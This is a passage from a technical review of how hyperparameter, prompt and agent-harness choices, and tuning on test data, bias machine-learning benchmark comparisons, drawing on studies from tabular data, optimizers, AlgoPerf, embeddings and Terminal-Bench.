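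Even a strong method can fail with hyperparameters chosen on another dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, RanPAC averaged 63.0% over 20 tasks with settings from the bird data. With settings from ImageNet-R, it averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, because accuracy collapsed in some runs.

Other comparisons in this field fix only part of the configuration. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) used the same network, optimizer and learning rate for every method, and a grid search only for method-specific settings, such as how strongly a method protects old knowledge. On a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, methods that protect important parameters failed completely when the model had to tell all ten digits apart. A better learning rate probably would not fix that. In an easier version, where the model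 is told which task it faces, two of these methods scored 98.6% and 99.1%. A shared learning rate that suits one method slightly better could explain the half-point difference.

### Defaults tuned on 118 datasets and tested on 90

Many small public datasets exist for tabular data, such as customer records or medical measurements in rows and columns, so researchers can tune default hyperparameters on some and test them on others. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) did this in *Better by Default* for three popular methods that combine decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and for their own neural network, RealMLP. They cite a study by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon in which three deep-learning methods did better on the datasets used in the papers that introduced them than on other datasets.

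Holzmüller and colleagues looked for default settings with the lowest typical error across 118 datasets, with separate defaults for classification and regression. They then froze them and tested them on 90 other datasets, after removing any that appeared in both groups. This works like ordinary validation, except that whole datasets take the place of single examples. The test group was also more varied, and its largest datasets had 500,000 rows, ten times as many as the largest in the tuning group.

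*Better by Default* compared three versions of each method: the library's defaults, tuned defaults, and a random search of 50 configurations for every split of every dataset. On the 90 test datasets, the tuned defaults of the tree methods were considerably better than the library's. RealMLP's tuned defaults did almost as well against the random search on the test datasets as on the datasets used to tune them.

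For the tree methods, the tuned defaults matched the full search on the 118 tuning datasets but fell behind it on the 90 new ones. Selection bias could explain this, since the defaults were chosen on the 118 datasets. But the new datasets were also of a different kind, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Results from the tuning datasets alone would have suggested that the tree methods hardly need tuning.

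The full search was also at a disadvantage because its ranges mostly came from earlier papers, while the tuned defaults could take values outside them, such as deeper trees for CatBoost. A search over wider ranges might have gained more over the defaults. All three versions still used some validation data, since every method except random forests needed a validation set to decide which epoch or how many trees to keep.

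Good defaults also offer an alternative to tuning one method at length. Holzmüller and colleagues trained all four methods once with tuned defaults and kept the one with the best validation score on each dataset. This took less time on average than a 50-step search on RealMLP or on one of the tree methods, and was competitive with the best of those searches. With the library's defaults and an older neural network, the same approach often lost to a fully tuned RealMLP. The comparison between "untuned" and tuned models therefore depends heavily on who set the defaults and how carefully.

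Different defaults can also change the conclusion about a single method. XGBoost with the defaults that Probst and colleagues published in 2019 beat XGBoost with the new defaults on the test group's classification datasets. Holzmüller and colleagues suggest that this happened because the earlier defaults came from datasets more like the test group, or because they use more trees. Measuring error differently also reduced the advantage of the tuned defaults.

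### Optimizers whose order depends on the search

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients (the measured slopes of the error) have been:

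step = α × m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients, v is an average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Most researchers leave ε at 10⁻⁸.

If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost constant and the step becomes (α/ε) × m. This is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε, so Adam can approximate momentum arbitrarily closely. Momentum in turn becomes SGD when its momentum coefficient is zero. With perfect tuning, Adam therefore cannot do worse than momentum, and momentum cannot do worse than SGD. If a results table shows Adam doing worse than momentum by more than chance allows, the hyperparameter search must have missed Adam's good settings.

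Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, used this fact to examine two published comparisons. In the first, Wilson and colleagues (2017) had found that Adam gave worse test errors than SGD. Choi and colleagues ran the same code on CIFAR-10, tuned only the starting learning rate, and got the same result. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers they compared reached nearly identical errors, so the ranking had come from the settings Wilson and colleagues left fixed. Wilson and colleagues had not tuned on the test set. They had chosen their runs by training loss, and choosing by validation data instead made no difference.

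The second was DeepOBS, a benchmark from 2019 that tuned only each optimizer's learning rate. There, Adam did worse than momentum on small photographs, and SGD did slightly better than both at predicting the text of *War and Peace*. With all the settings tuned, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD, as the mathematics requires.

The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, NAdam, a variant of Adam, reached a validation accuracy of 77.1% with ε at 9,475, close to a trillion times the usual default. Momentum had the best published result with standard image preparation, 76.5%. Larger values of ε also need a larger learning rate, so changing ε alone would not have worked. A researcher who kept the defaults, or tried one or two values of ε, could easily conclude that momentum is better.

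Giving every optimizer the same list of values does not solve this. Choi and colleagues point out that hyperparameters with the same name can have different meanings, or even different units. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates larger momentum values than ordinary momentum, so a list that suits one puts the other at a disadvantage. They gave each optimizer its own ranges, found through preliminary searches on the same tasks, and repeated the search when a range turned out badly. They say this preparatory effort is hard to quantify. Their results show that the 2017 and 2019 rankings were not stable, but their own ranges also rest on earlier experience with these models.

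### AlgoPerf and one setting for every task

AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms that makes the handling of hyperparameters part of the rules. Entrants submit a complete algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a set score on several tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first round, with 18 entries, eight main tasks and two sets of rules:

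- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers try five configurations from it on each task and count the fastest.
- **Self-tuning.** The algorithm runs once on each task, with the same settings everywhere or with adjustments that it makes while the clock is running. It gets three times as long.

Only the self-tuning rules forbid separate tuning for each task. Five externally tuned entries beat the organisers' baseline, but only one self-tuning entry did, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW. That entry would have come eighth under the external rules, and the external winner was about 24% faster on the seven tasks that both could finish.

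To discourage entrants from fitting their settings to the public tasks, the organisers also added six altered versions of them once all entries were final, for example with a different layer type. An entry that failed an altered version lost its score on the original, which cancelled nine scores across the two rule sets. Without the altered tasks, only two entries would have swapped places, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping these tasks because they required too many resources. They add that the threat of hidden tasks may have kept entrants from overfitting.

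*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 results, which come from a newer version with nine tasks and cover only the self-tuning rules. None of the 13 entries reached more than six of the nine targets, and none reached the target for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

To see how much performance is lost by using one configuration for every task, Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 random configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means twice as fast as required. If a run stopped short of the target, they estimated the time it would have needed, and scored it zero if that estimate exceeded twice the time allowed. Then they compared the best single configuration for all nine tasks with the best configuration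 for each task.

| Optimizer | Best configuration for each task | Best single configuration | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when each task has its own settings, and NAdamW is slightly ahead when all tasks share the same settings. AdEMAMix and DiLoCo also change places. Both rankings are valid, but they apply to different situations. A team that trains one kind of model repeatedly can tune its settings and would prefer Muon, whereas a team with one attempt at an unfamiliar task would have reason to choose NAdamW.

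Both columns are probably somewhat too high, because the same runs were used to choose the configurations and to score them. The excess should be larger where each task uses the best of 100 configurations, since luck partly averages out when one configuration is chosen across nine tasks. The true loss from sharing a setting is therefore probably a little smaller than the table suggests. NAdamW's lead of 0.06 is also small for a result without error bars.

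Kasimbeg and colleagues' search ranges were unequal too. DiLoCo's learning rate could vary about threefold and NAdamW's 500-fold. Only 1% of DiLoCo's configurations did badly across the tasks, compared with 70% of NAdamW's, and they take this as evidence that DiLoCo is easy to tune. Much of that difference may come from the narrow range, which kept DiLoCo close to values that already worked.

Two entries in the competition show how much fixed hyperparameters can affect a result. Muon came sixth with a score of 0.42, but the same code would have scored 0.31 with the hyperparameters from another Muon entry, which is roughly the difference between sixth and ninth place. The second-placed entry, AdEMAMix, adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, a common form of Adam. Its settings phased in the average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the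 average had hardly any effect and the entry behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry that did use the average came twelfth. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, that entry came second.

### Atari games

Researchers who train agents to play Atari video games have long used the same hyperparameters for every game. The best-known example is DeepMind's deep Q-network of 2015, which learned 49 games from screen images. Its developers chose the hyperparameters in an informal search on five of the games, including Pong and Breakout, and used the same values for the rest.

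Researchers usually train and score an agent on the same game, so they have no validation games unless they set some aside. Selection bias therefore affects the scores on the five tuning games but not those on the other 44. An average over all 49 mixes the two, and a reader can separate them only if the paper names the tuning games. The distinction also weakens once results on all 49 games are public, because a later researcher who adopts the settings of the highest-scoring agent relies on a choice based on every game.

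As in AlgoPerf, a single setting for dozens of games is a compromise for each game. Defaults can also suit these agents badly. Choi and colleagues note that when Hessel and colleagues built a successor to the deep Q-network in 2017, they set Adam's ε to 0.00015, which is 15,000 times its usual value.

### When a comparison with fixed settings is fair

A fair comparison requires knowing where each hyperparameter value came from. Citing earlier work is not enough, because the earlier researchers may have tuned on the same test set. If they did, the comparison needs values tuned on a different dataset, or retuned on data held out from training.

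Each method's settings also need to be chosen with similar care. A new method has an advantage if its developers refined its defaults over months while its rivals use library defaults, even if nobody looked at the test set. Holzmüller and colleagues avoided much of this problem by tuning new defaults for the tree methods on the same 118 datasets they used for their own network, although they had also designed the network on those datasets. Cha and Cho gave every method 30 configurations. Equal numbers are only roughly fair, but readers can at least see how much tuning each method received.

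The data used for tuning should resemble the data on which people will use the method. EASE fell from second place to last when its settings came from photographs of birds, so a comparison that fixes settings using very different data mostly tests how well those settings transfer. Such a test is useful for a method meant to work without tuning, but it is weak evidence about which method would perform best after tuning.

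A researcher can check how much the fixed values matter by running the comparison at a second reasonable setting for each method. If the order stays the same and the lead is larger than the change in any method's score, the choice of setting probably did not decide the result. In the bird example, A leads by 0.7 points when both methods use a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering the rate to 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B raises A's test accuracy by 0.5 points and B's by 1.5, which puts B ahead by 0.3. Two extra training runs would have shown that A's lead depended on the learning rate.

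## Prompts and agent settings as hyperparameters

Scoring a ready-made language model usually involves no training, so there is no learning rate or number of epochs to fix, but the researcher still has to choose other settings. One is the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. It may include worked examples, whose choice and order affect the answers. Another is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, a program called the harness determines which tools it has, what it remembers and when it stops. A researcher who tries several configurations of these settings and reports the best test score has tuned on the test set.

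The choice of harness can change a score substantially. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored from 33.9% to 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, ran five existing harnesses on four benchmarks, with one model per benchmark. OpenCode scored highest on Terminal-Bench, with 60.7%, and lowest on a research benchmark, with 43.4% against 70.1% for the best harness. No default suits every task, so researchers have good reason to try several. However, many of these benchmarks consist only of test items, so researchers have no validation set unless they set some items aside.

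### Two prompts on ten planning tasks

In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), Silver defines prompt fiddling as changing a prompt to raise the score on test data that was supposed to be held out. Prompts leave more room for this than numeric settings because they can be changed in endless ways, down to punctuation and line breaks. Researchers often publish their full prompts so that reviewers can judge how much tuning went into them. Silver tested whether this works by adjusting one prompt to raise GPT-4.1's score on ten planning tasks to 80%, and another to lower it to 30%.

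One prompt describes the model as an AI planner and includes an instruction to reason step by step and an example of the output format. The other is an instruction to narrate a story in which an agent takes its actions one by one. The story prompt did better, reaching 80%, but a reader could not tell that from the wording, or how much either prompt had been adjusted.

Ten tasks are far too few to show that the story prompt is better. Eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%, and three out of ten with a rate between about 7% and 65%. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07, which overstates the evidence because Silver picked both prompts for their extreme scores. If a researcher tries 20 prompts that each truly solve half of such tasks, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one solves eight or more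 is about two-thirds. Silver doesn't report how many versions it took to reach either score. The demonstration still supports its main point, since a reviewer can't tell from a published prompt whether its score came from better wording or from luck.

### Few-shot results that needed many examples

Prompts chosen on a proper validation set can also make a comparison misleading. Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of labelled examples, often placed in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that earlier studies, including the work on GPT-3, had used large validation sets to choose prompts. They argue that a method that uses many labelled examples to choose its prompt should be compared with ordinary supervised methods that use the same total number of labels.

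Perez and colleagues also tested prompt selection without the extra labels, using nine language models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had up to 16 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. When they chose prompts by cross-validation on those five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the prompt that did best on held-out data. Cross-validation closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

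Selection bias probably accounts for a little of the 5-to-7-point gap, because the best prompt seems to have been scored on the same examples used to choose it. With about 12 prompts and up to 1,000 examples for each kind of question, that bias should be around one point. Most of the gap therefore comes from the extra labels, which a results table headed "5-shot" does not show.

Perez and colleagues also doubted papers that claimed to have avoided validation data by setting hyperparameters by educated guess. The methods in those papers were so elaborate that their designers had probably looked at validation results at some point. Learning rates copied from earlier work raise the same problem.

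### Moving a text-embedding model up the ranking

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how far the choice of prompt can move a text-embedding model in a ranking. Software uses these models to search for or group similar passages. Their standard benchmark, MTEB, scores each model with one prompt per task, and the model's contributor may supply that prompt.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open models on 11 MTEB datasets. For each dataset, they had three language models write 15 prompts each, then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 prompts. They scored every model with every prompt and combined the results into one ranking by giving points for a model's position on each dataset. With the default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 held the top two places, e5-large came third, and three sizes of BGE filled the last three places.

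When one model used its best prompts and its rivals used their worst, any of the six models could rank first, including the smallest BGE model, which had ranked last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this result as an upper limit, which applies when one party controls every prompt, as in a company's own comparison table. Contributors to a public leaderboard cannot choose bad prompts for their competitors.

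In a milder case, one contributor tunes its prompts and everyone else keeps the defaults. Tuning this way moved the large BGE model from fifth to third, ahead of e5-large. The effect is smaller in the study's uncertainty analysis, which redraws the datasets and prompts 1,000 times. The large BGE model's average rank improves from 4.1 to 3.9, still behind e5-large at 3.1, while the small BGE model's improves from 5.6 to 4.2. Choosing the best prompts for each of the three leading models left their average ranks unchanged. In this study, one-sided prompt tuning therefore raised only the weaker models, by about one place.

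Some of that gain is a real improvement. The BGE models' default prompt is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, even classifying film reviews. On several tasks, their reported scores are near the bottom of the range that other reasonable prompts produce. These low scores come from a badly fixed hyperparameter, and a contributor who corrects it has found a better way to use the model. Differences between prompts can also be far larger than sampling error. On one classification task, KaLM scored 0.958 with its best prompt and 0.808 with its worst. But Kostiuk and Enevoldsen chose and scored the prompts on the same data, so their results don't show how much of each gain would carry over to new texts. They also tested only small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

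Software can also search for prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two search programs to tune prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. They scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate pool of questions. Reporting the highest score on that pool gave results that were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

Those figures overstate the luck involved. The reference value is an average of the scores of all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights, so the gap includes the winner's real advantage over the other prompts. The same tables contain a better estimate, obtained by picking the winner on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half and averaging over repeated splits. The highest score exceeds this estimate by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a more reasonable measure of the selection bias.

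### Loops that keep whatever scores higher

Some systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions and keeping any change that raises a measured score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, an analysis published in October, studied loops of this kind:

1. Show the model its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and ask for four rewrites.
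2. Score each rewrite on a small fixed set of questions, the selection set.
3. If the best rewrite scores higher than the current instruction, replace the instruction.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds with the same selection set.

The measured gain at each step is the true gain, plus the new instruction's luck on the selection set, minus the old instruction's luck. In the first round, the old instruction's luck averages zero because it has not yet been through selection, while the winner of four rewrites tends to have been lucky. Every round uses the same questions, so an instruction has the same luck when it is later compared with its own rewrites. The luck of the intermediate versions therefore cancels when the steps are added up, and the total measured gain exceeds the true gain by the final instruction's luck minus the first instruction's luck.

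With a small selection set, a worse instruction can score higher by chance. If two instructions give different results on a tenth of the questions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 8 points on 16 questions and 2 points on 256. A rewrite that is truly 8 points worse than the current instruction still scores higher on 16 questions about one time in six. When it does, it appears about 4 points better, so the measurement overstates its effect by about 12 points. This matters because most rewrites are harmful. In the exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they would replace.

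Hu and Tang then ran a study with hypotheses written down beforehand, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on question classification, banking queries and school mathematics. They also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. The loop's final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Measured gains from first-round changes were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. For changes that replaced an already selected instruction, the figures were 5.2, 1.9 and 0.5 points. The smaller errors with 16 and 64 questions may have arisen because each new rewrite had to beat a score that already contained some luck. This could make a loop more cautious, but it could also cause the loop to reject real improvements. Hu and Tang did not establish which effect was larger.

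The overstatement is easiest to see when the starting instruction is already good. The next table gives gains in percentage points for loops run by a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and for GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that returns the candidate with the best validation score. Both started from instructions or programs that earlier runs had improved.

| System and task | Measured gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Measured gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
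|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, question classification | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, banking queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question classification | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, banking queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, most or all of the measured gain was luck. The loop results come from only four runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but four more runs showed the same overall pattern. The paper that introduced GEPA reports accuracy on separate test sets, so this finding applies to the optimizer's internal scores, not its published gains.

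A larger selection set sometimes produced better instructions as well as more accurate reported results. On question classification, one Qwen2.5 model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, but it did not clearly rise on school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang tested only instructions, with fixed scoring rules, so these effects may differ in size for agents, whose results also vary between attempts.

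### Agent benchmarks without held-out tasks

When a loop uses the benchmark itself as its selection set, its selection score is a result tuned on test data. This happens easily with agent benchmarks because many are small and have no other tasks to tune on. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) judged whether each of 17 agent benchmarks held out the right kind of data. For example, an agent meant for any task on the web needs to be tested on tasks its developers have not seen. Only five benchmarks met the standard, even though a stated plan to add held-out data earned credit. Seven had no held-out data and no indication that any would be added.

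They illustrate the consequences with WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, over ten points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, STeP reaches a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses, and it would not help on an unfamiliar site.

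The procedures do solve the benchmark's tasks, so this differs from picking the luckiest of several scores. The score might drop little on a new random sample of similar tasks from the same websites. Only new websites or changed layouts would expose the weakness. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that STeP's developers were studying how to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, which makes the design reasonable for their purpose. The leaderboard still ranks STeP alongside agents built for general use. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how much of the 35.8% depended on these procedures.

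### Harnesses tuned on Terminal-Bench

By 2026, researchers were using agents to rewrite harnesses automatically, often with Terminal-Bench as both the selection set and the test set. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and propose new ones. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses. They disclose that they searched and scored on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. They call this "standard practice", citing public accounts by other teams, and argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that splitting it would weaken the search. They also checked the resulting harnesses for task-specific text.

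Their harness solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one or two tasks more than Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that solved 74.7%. By the best-of-K formula, the best of 60 equally good harnesses would score about 4.6 points too high at this level if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Rival teams also tuned on the benchmark, which offsets some of this bias in the comparison, but nobody knows whether they tried as many versions.

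Lee and colleagues did hold out test data in their other experiments, and the search's improvements held on that data. A harness chosen on 250 olympiad mathematics problems raised accuracy on 200 new ones by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. In text classification, the selected harness scored 48.6% on the test sets, against 40.9% for the best earlier method. The highest score on the search data was 56.7%, but it may have come from a different harness, so the 8-point gap is only a rough indication of how much the search scores overstated test accuracy.

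Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, also searched on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, for ten rounds. They argue that the resulting harness did not overfit, because it helped other models and did slightly better than the original harness on SWE-bench Verified. But the other models were tested on the same tasks used for the search, so their gains of 5.1 to 10.1 points show transfer between models but not between tasks.

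Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave a version of the same method a proper split. They searched on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study and test | Original harness | Harness after search |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, the 89 tasks used for the search | 69.7% | 77.0% |
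| Lin and colleagues, 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, the 89 tasks used for the search | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 34 tasks not used for the search | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Across the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, the average on the 34 held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. They describe this as a tendency towards severe overfitting. Their results show that the gains did not carry over, but are weak evidence that the overfitting was severe, because the average gain on the tasks used for the search was only 2.1 points. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a true gain of several points. Their version of Lin and colleagues' method ran for fewer rounds and left out a step that collects ideas from public sources, so the full method might have done better.

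Wang and colleagues also compared the search with giving the agent more attempts. When the agent had no access to the benchmark's answer checks, letting it try each task five times and pick its own best attempt raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%. Rewriting the harness with the same number of attempts gave 67.4%. Some of the apparent gain from a better harness may therefore come from the extra attempts.

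The search worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite its harness while playing each game raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent is meant to learn from a game's feedback as it plays, so this is not tuning on test data in the usual sense. The result does not show that a harness made for one game would help on another.

### What splitting a small benchmark costs

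Several 2026 papers separate the tasks used for tuning from those used for scoring. *Turbo Harness* (2026) divides SWE-bench Verified into 251 training, 99 validation and 150 test tasks. *Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (2026) develops its method on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 44 Terminal-Bench tasks, and scores it on another 100 and 45, respectively. In the benchmark by Ursekar and colleagues, the agent improving a harness receives detailed results on the development tasks but only an overall score on the validation tasks, and the test tasks stay hidden until it submits a final version.

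The name of a split does not always match how it is used. *Self-Harness* (2026) hides its "held-out" tasks from the model that proposes changes, but uses the results on them to decide which changes to accept, so those tasks are a validation set.

Splitting also makes small test sets smaller. *MemoHarness* (2026) reserves a fifth of Terminal-Bench for testing, which leaves 18 tasks. Each is worth 5.6 points, and a score of 70% has a standard error of about 11 points. With 45 test tasks, the standard error is still about 7 points, as large as the gain that Lin and colleagues reported. On SWE-bench Verified, even 500 tasks were not enough to separate the leading entries. A held-out score on a few dozen tasks is free of selection bias, but it is usually too noisy to show which of two similar harnesses is better.

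## Practices that reduce the problem, and the dispute over disclosed test tuning

Most benchmarks have far more labelled data than Terminal-Bench, so researchers can usually hold out some training examples as a validation set even if the benchmark does not include one.

### Validation data from the training set

Zhang and Zhao used this recipe when they corrected the evaluation of their AutoML system:

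1. Set aside a fifth of the training data as a validation set.
2. Train every candidate on the rest and score it on the validation set.
3. Take the candidate with the best validation score and train it again on all the training data, which is called refitting.
4. Score the refitted model on the test set once.

Their training data made up 80% of each dataset, so after the validation split the search trained on only 64%. Refitting on the full 80% takes one extra training run and recovers most of the performance lost to the split. In their re-run, refitting raised the system's win rate by more than tuning on the test set had. But refitting can't correct a poor choice made in the search. On a small dataset, a large network may lose to a simple model when both train on 64% of the data, even if it would have won with 80%.

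Refitting also causes a problem for neural networks if the validation set was used to decide when to stop training. Once those examples join the training data, no validation data is left for making that decision.

### The tune split and frozen epochs

Van der Goot blamed the growing use of test sets in language processing on researchers using the development set both to pick checkpoints and to compare versions of a method. In 2021 he proposed a fourth portion of the data, the tune split, for picking checkpoints. Researchers then compare versions on the development set and confirm the main result on the test set. For the final run, they add the tune split to the training data and pick the checkpoint on the development set, which they no longer need for comparing versions.

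He tried this with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical links between the words of a sentence, on data in nine languages. For each language he set aside 1,000 sentences each for tuning, development and testing. The alternative setup added the tune split to the training data and used the development set for tuning as well. The two setups led to different hyperparameters for all nine languages with one parser and for six with the other. Yet none of the 18 differences in final test score was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.8 points. With both parsers, the setup with a separate tune split scored about 0.1 points lower on average. The paper's conclusion mentions a clear improvement for one parser, but its results don't show one.

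The experiment therefore suggests that the tune split does little harm to the final model. The split is meant to let researchers compare versions and study errors without using the test set. Van der Goot did not measure whether people who have a tune split evaluate fewer models on test data.

Van der Goot later described his frustration with the method in *Reflections on the tune split*. Holding out another split can noticeably lower performance unless data are plentiful. The models from the experiments can't serve as the final models, which need another round of training. He also had to invent a new way to divide each existing dataset, and he changed his rule for doing so within a year.

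The researcher now prefers to treat the number of epochs like any other hyperparameter. He tunes it once, keeps it fixed for the remaining experiments and always takes the model from the last epoch. His software lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the last epoch a fairly safe choice. He usually trains for 20 epochs.

Fixing the number of epochs needs no extra split and gives the researcher a stopping point when refitting the model. It also leaves far fewer scores to choose from, since each configuration yields one score instead of one per epoch. But as with any fixed setting, a number of epochs that suits one version of a method may suit another badly. Van der Goot bases his recommendation on his own experience and reports no controlled comparison with the tune split.

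### One validation split or several

A configuration can score well or badly on a single validation split by chance. Five-fold cross-validation on the development data reduces this risk by selecting the configuration with the best average score across five folds, but the search takes about five times as much training.

Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Each search tried 50 configurations, and the winner was retrained on all the development images and scored on a large test set. The estimation error is the difference between the winner's validation score and its test score, both measured as AUROC. The table shows how much cross-validation improved on a single split:

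| Development images | X-rays: reduction in estimation error | X-rays: gain in test AUROC | Skin lesions: reduction in estimation error | Skin lesions: gain in test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.109 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

With 100 X-rays, a single split leaves 20 for validation, and only four or five of those show pneumonia, so the validation score predicts the test result poorly. Cross-validation helped much less with choosing a better model than with predicting the test result. On a third dataset, with 200 classes and at least 2,000 images, the choice of validation method hardly mattered. A researcher with a separate test set therefore gains little from cross-validation unless the development data are very small. Cross-validation is more useful to someone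 who must rely on the validation score.

Buturović also argues that moving images between partitions does not remove the effects of a small sample. This is a reason against a tune split on small datasets, where it is better to use all the development data for cross-validation and then refit.

*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) proposes an alternative that needs less computation, drawing a new random validation split for every configuration, and found that this often made a single split competitive with cross-validation. Buturović found no consistent benefit for the final model, and the estimation error was larger than with a fixed split in 11 of 12 conditions on the medical images. This is probably because differences in how easy the splits are cancel out only between configurations scored on the same split. With a new split each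 time, the selected configuration may simply be the one scored on the easiest images.

On tabular data, the choice of validation method can change which model looks best. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, re-ran two models from TabZilla, a benchmark with 36 datasets. The original benchmark tried at most 30 configurations per model on a single split, with tight time limits. The new runs used 100, first with a single split and then with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average log loss, an error measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, so lower is better.

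| Model | Original benchmark | Single split, 100 configurations | Five-fold cross-validation, 100 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Simple neural network | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

With cross-validation, the simple network outranked all 18 models in the original results. Later papers had claimed progress by comparing their methods only with those published results, so some of that progress may have come from better tuning.

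Most of the network's improvement came from the longer search, before cross-validation was added. The original benchmark had also reported that certain properties of a dataset predict whether neural networks or trees do better on it. Those patterns largely disappeared with the longer search alone, on a single split.

Part of the gain from cross-validation comes from averaging models. Tschalzev and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five models from the five folds, which usually improves accuracy by itself. Consistent with this, *TabArena* (2025), another tabular benchmark, found that a single validation split greatly underestimates every model's performance and favours models that already combine several models internally.

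Cross-validation also takes a lot of compute. Tschalzev and colleagues left out four large datasets because training 500 models on each was infeasible. The 2025 survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* warns that tuning on a single split can be unstable, but that cross-validation makes the search much less efficient.

### Hidden labels and the Ladder

All of these practices rely on researchers following them. Hiding the test labels reduces this reliance, and van der Goot thinks it should be standard in natural language processing. However, someone has to run a server to score submissions, and researchers may instead tune and report on the public development set, as many did with GLUE.

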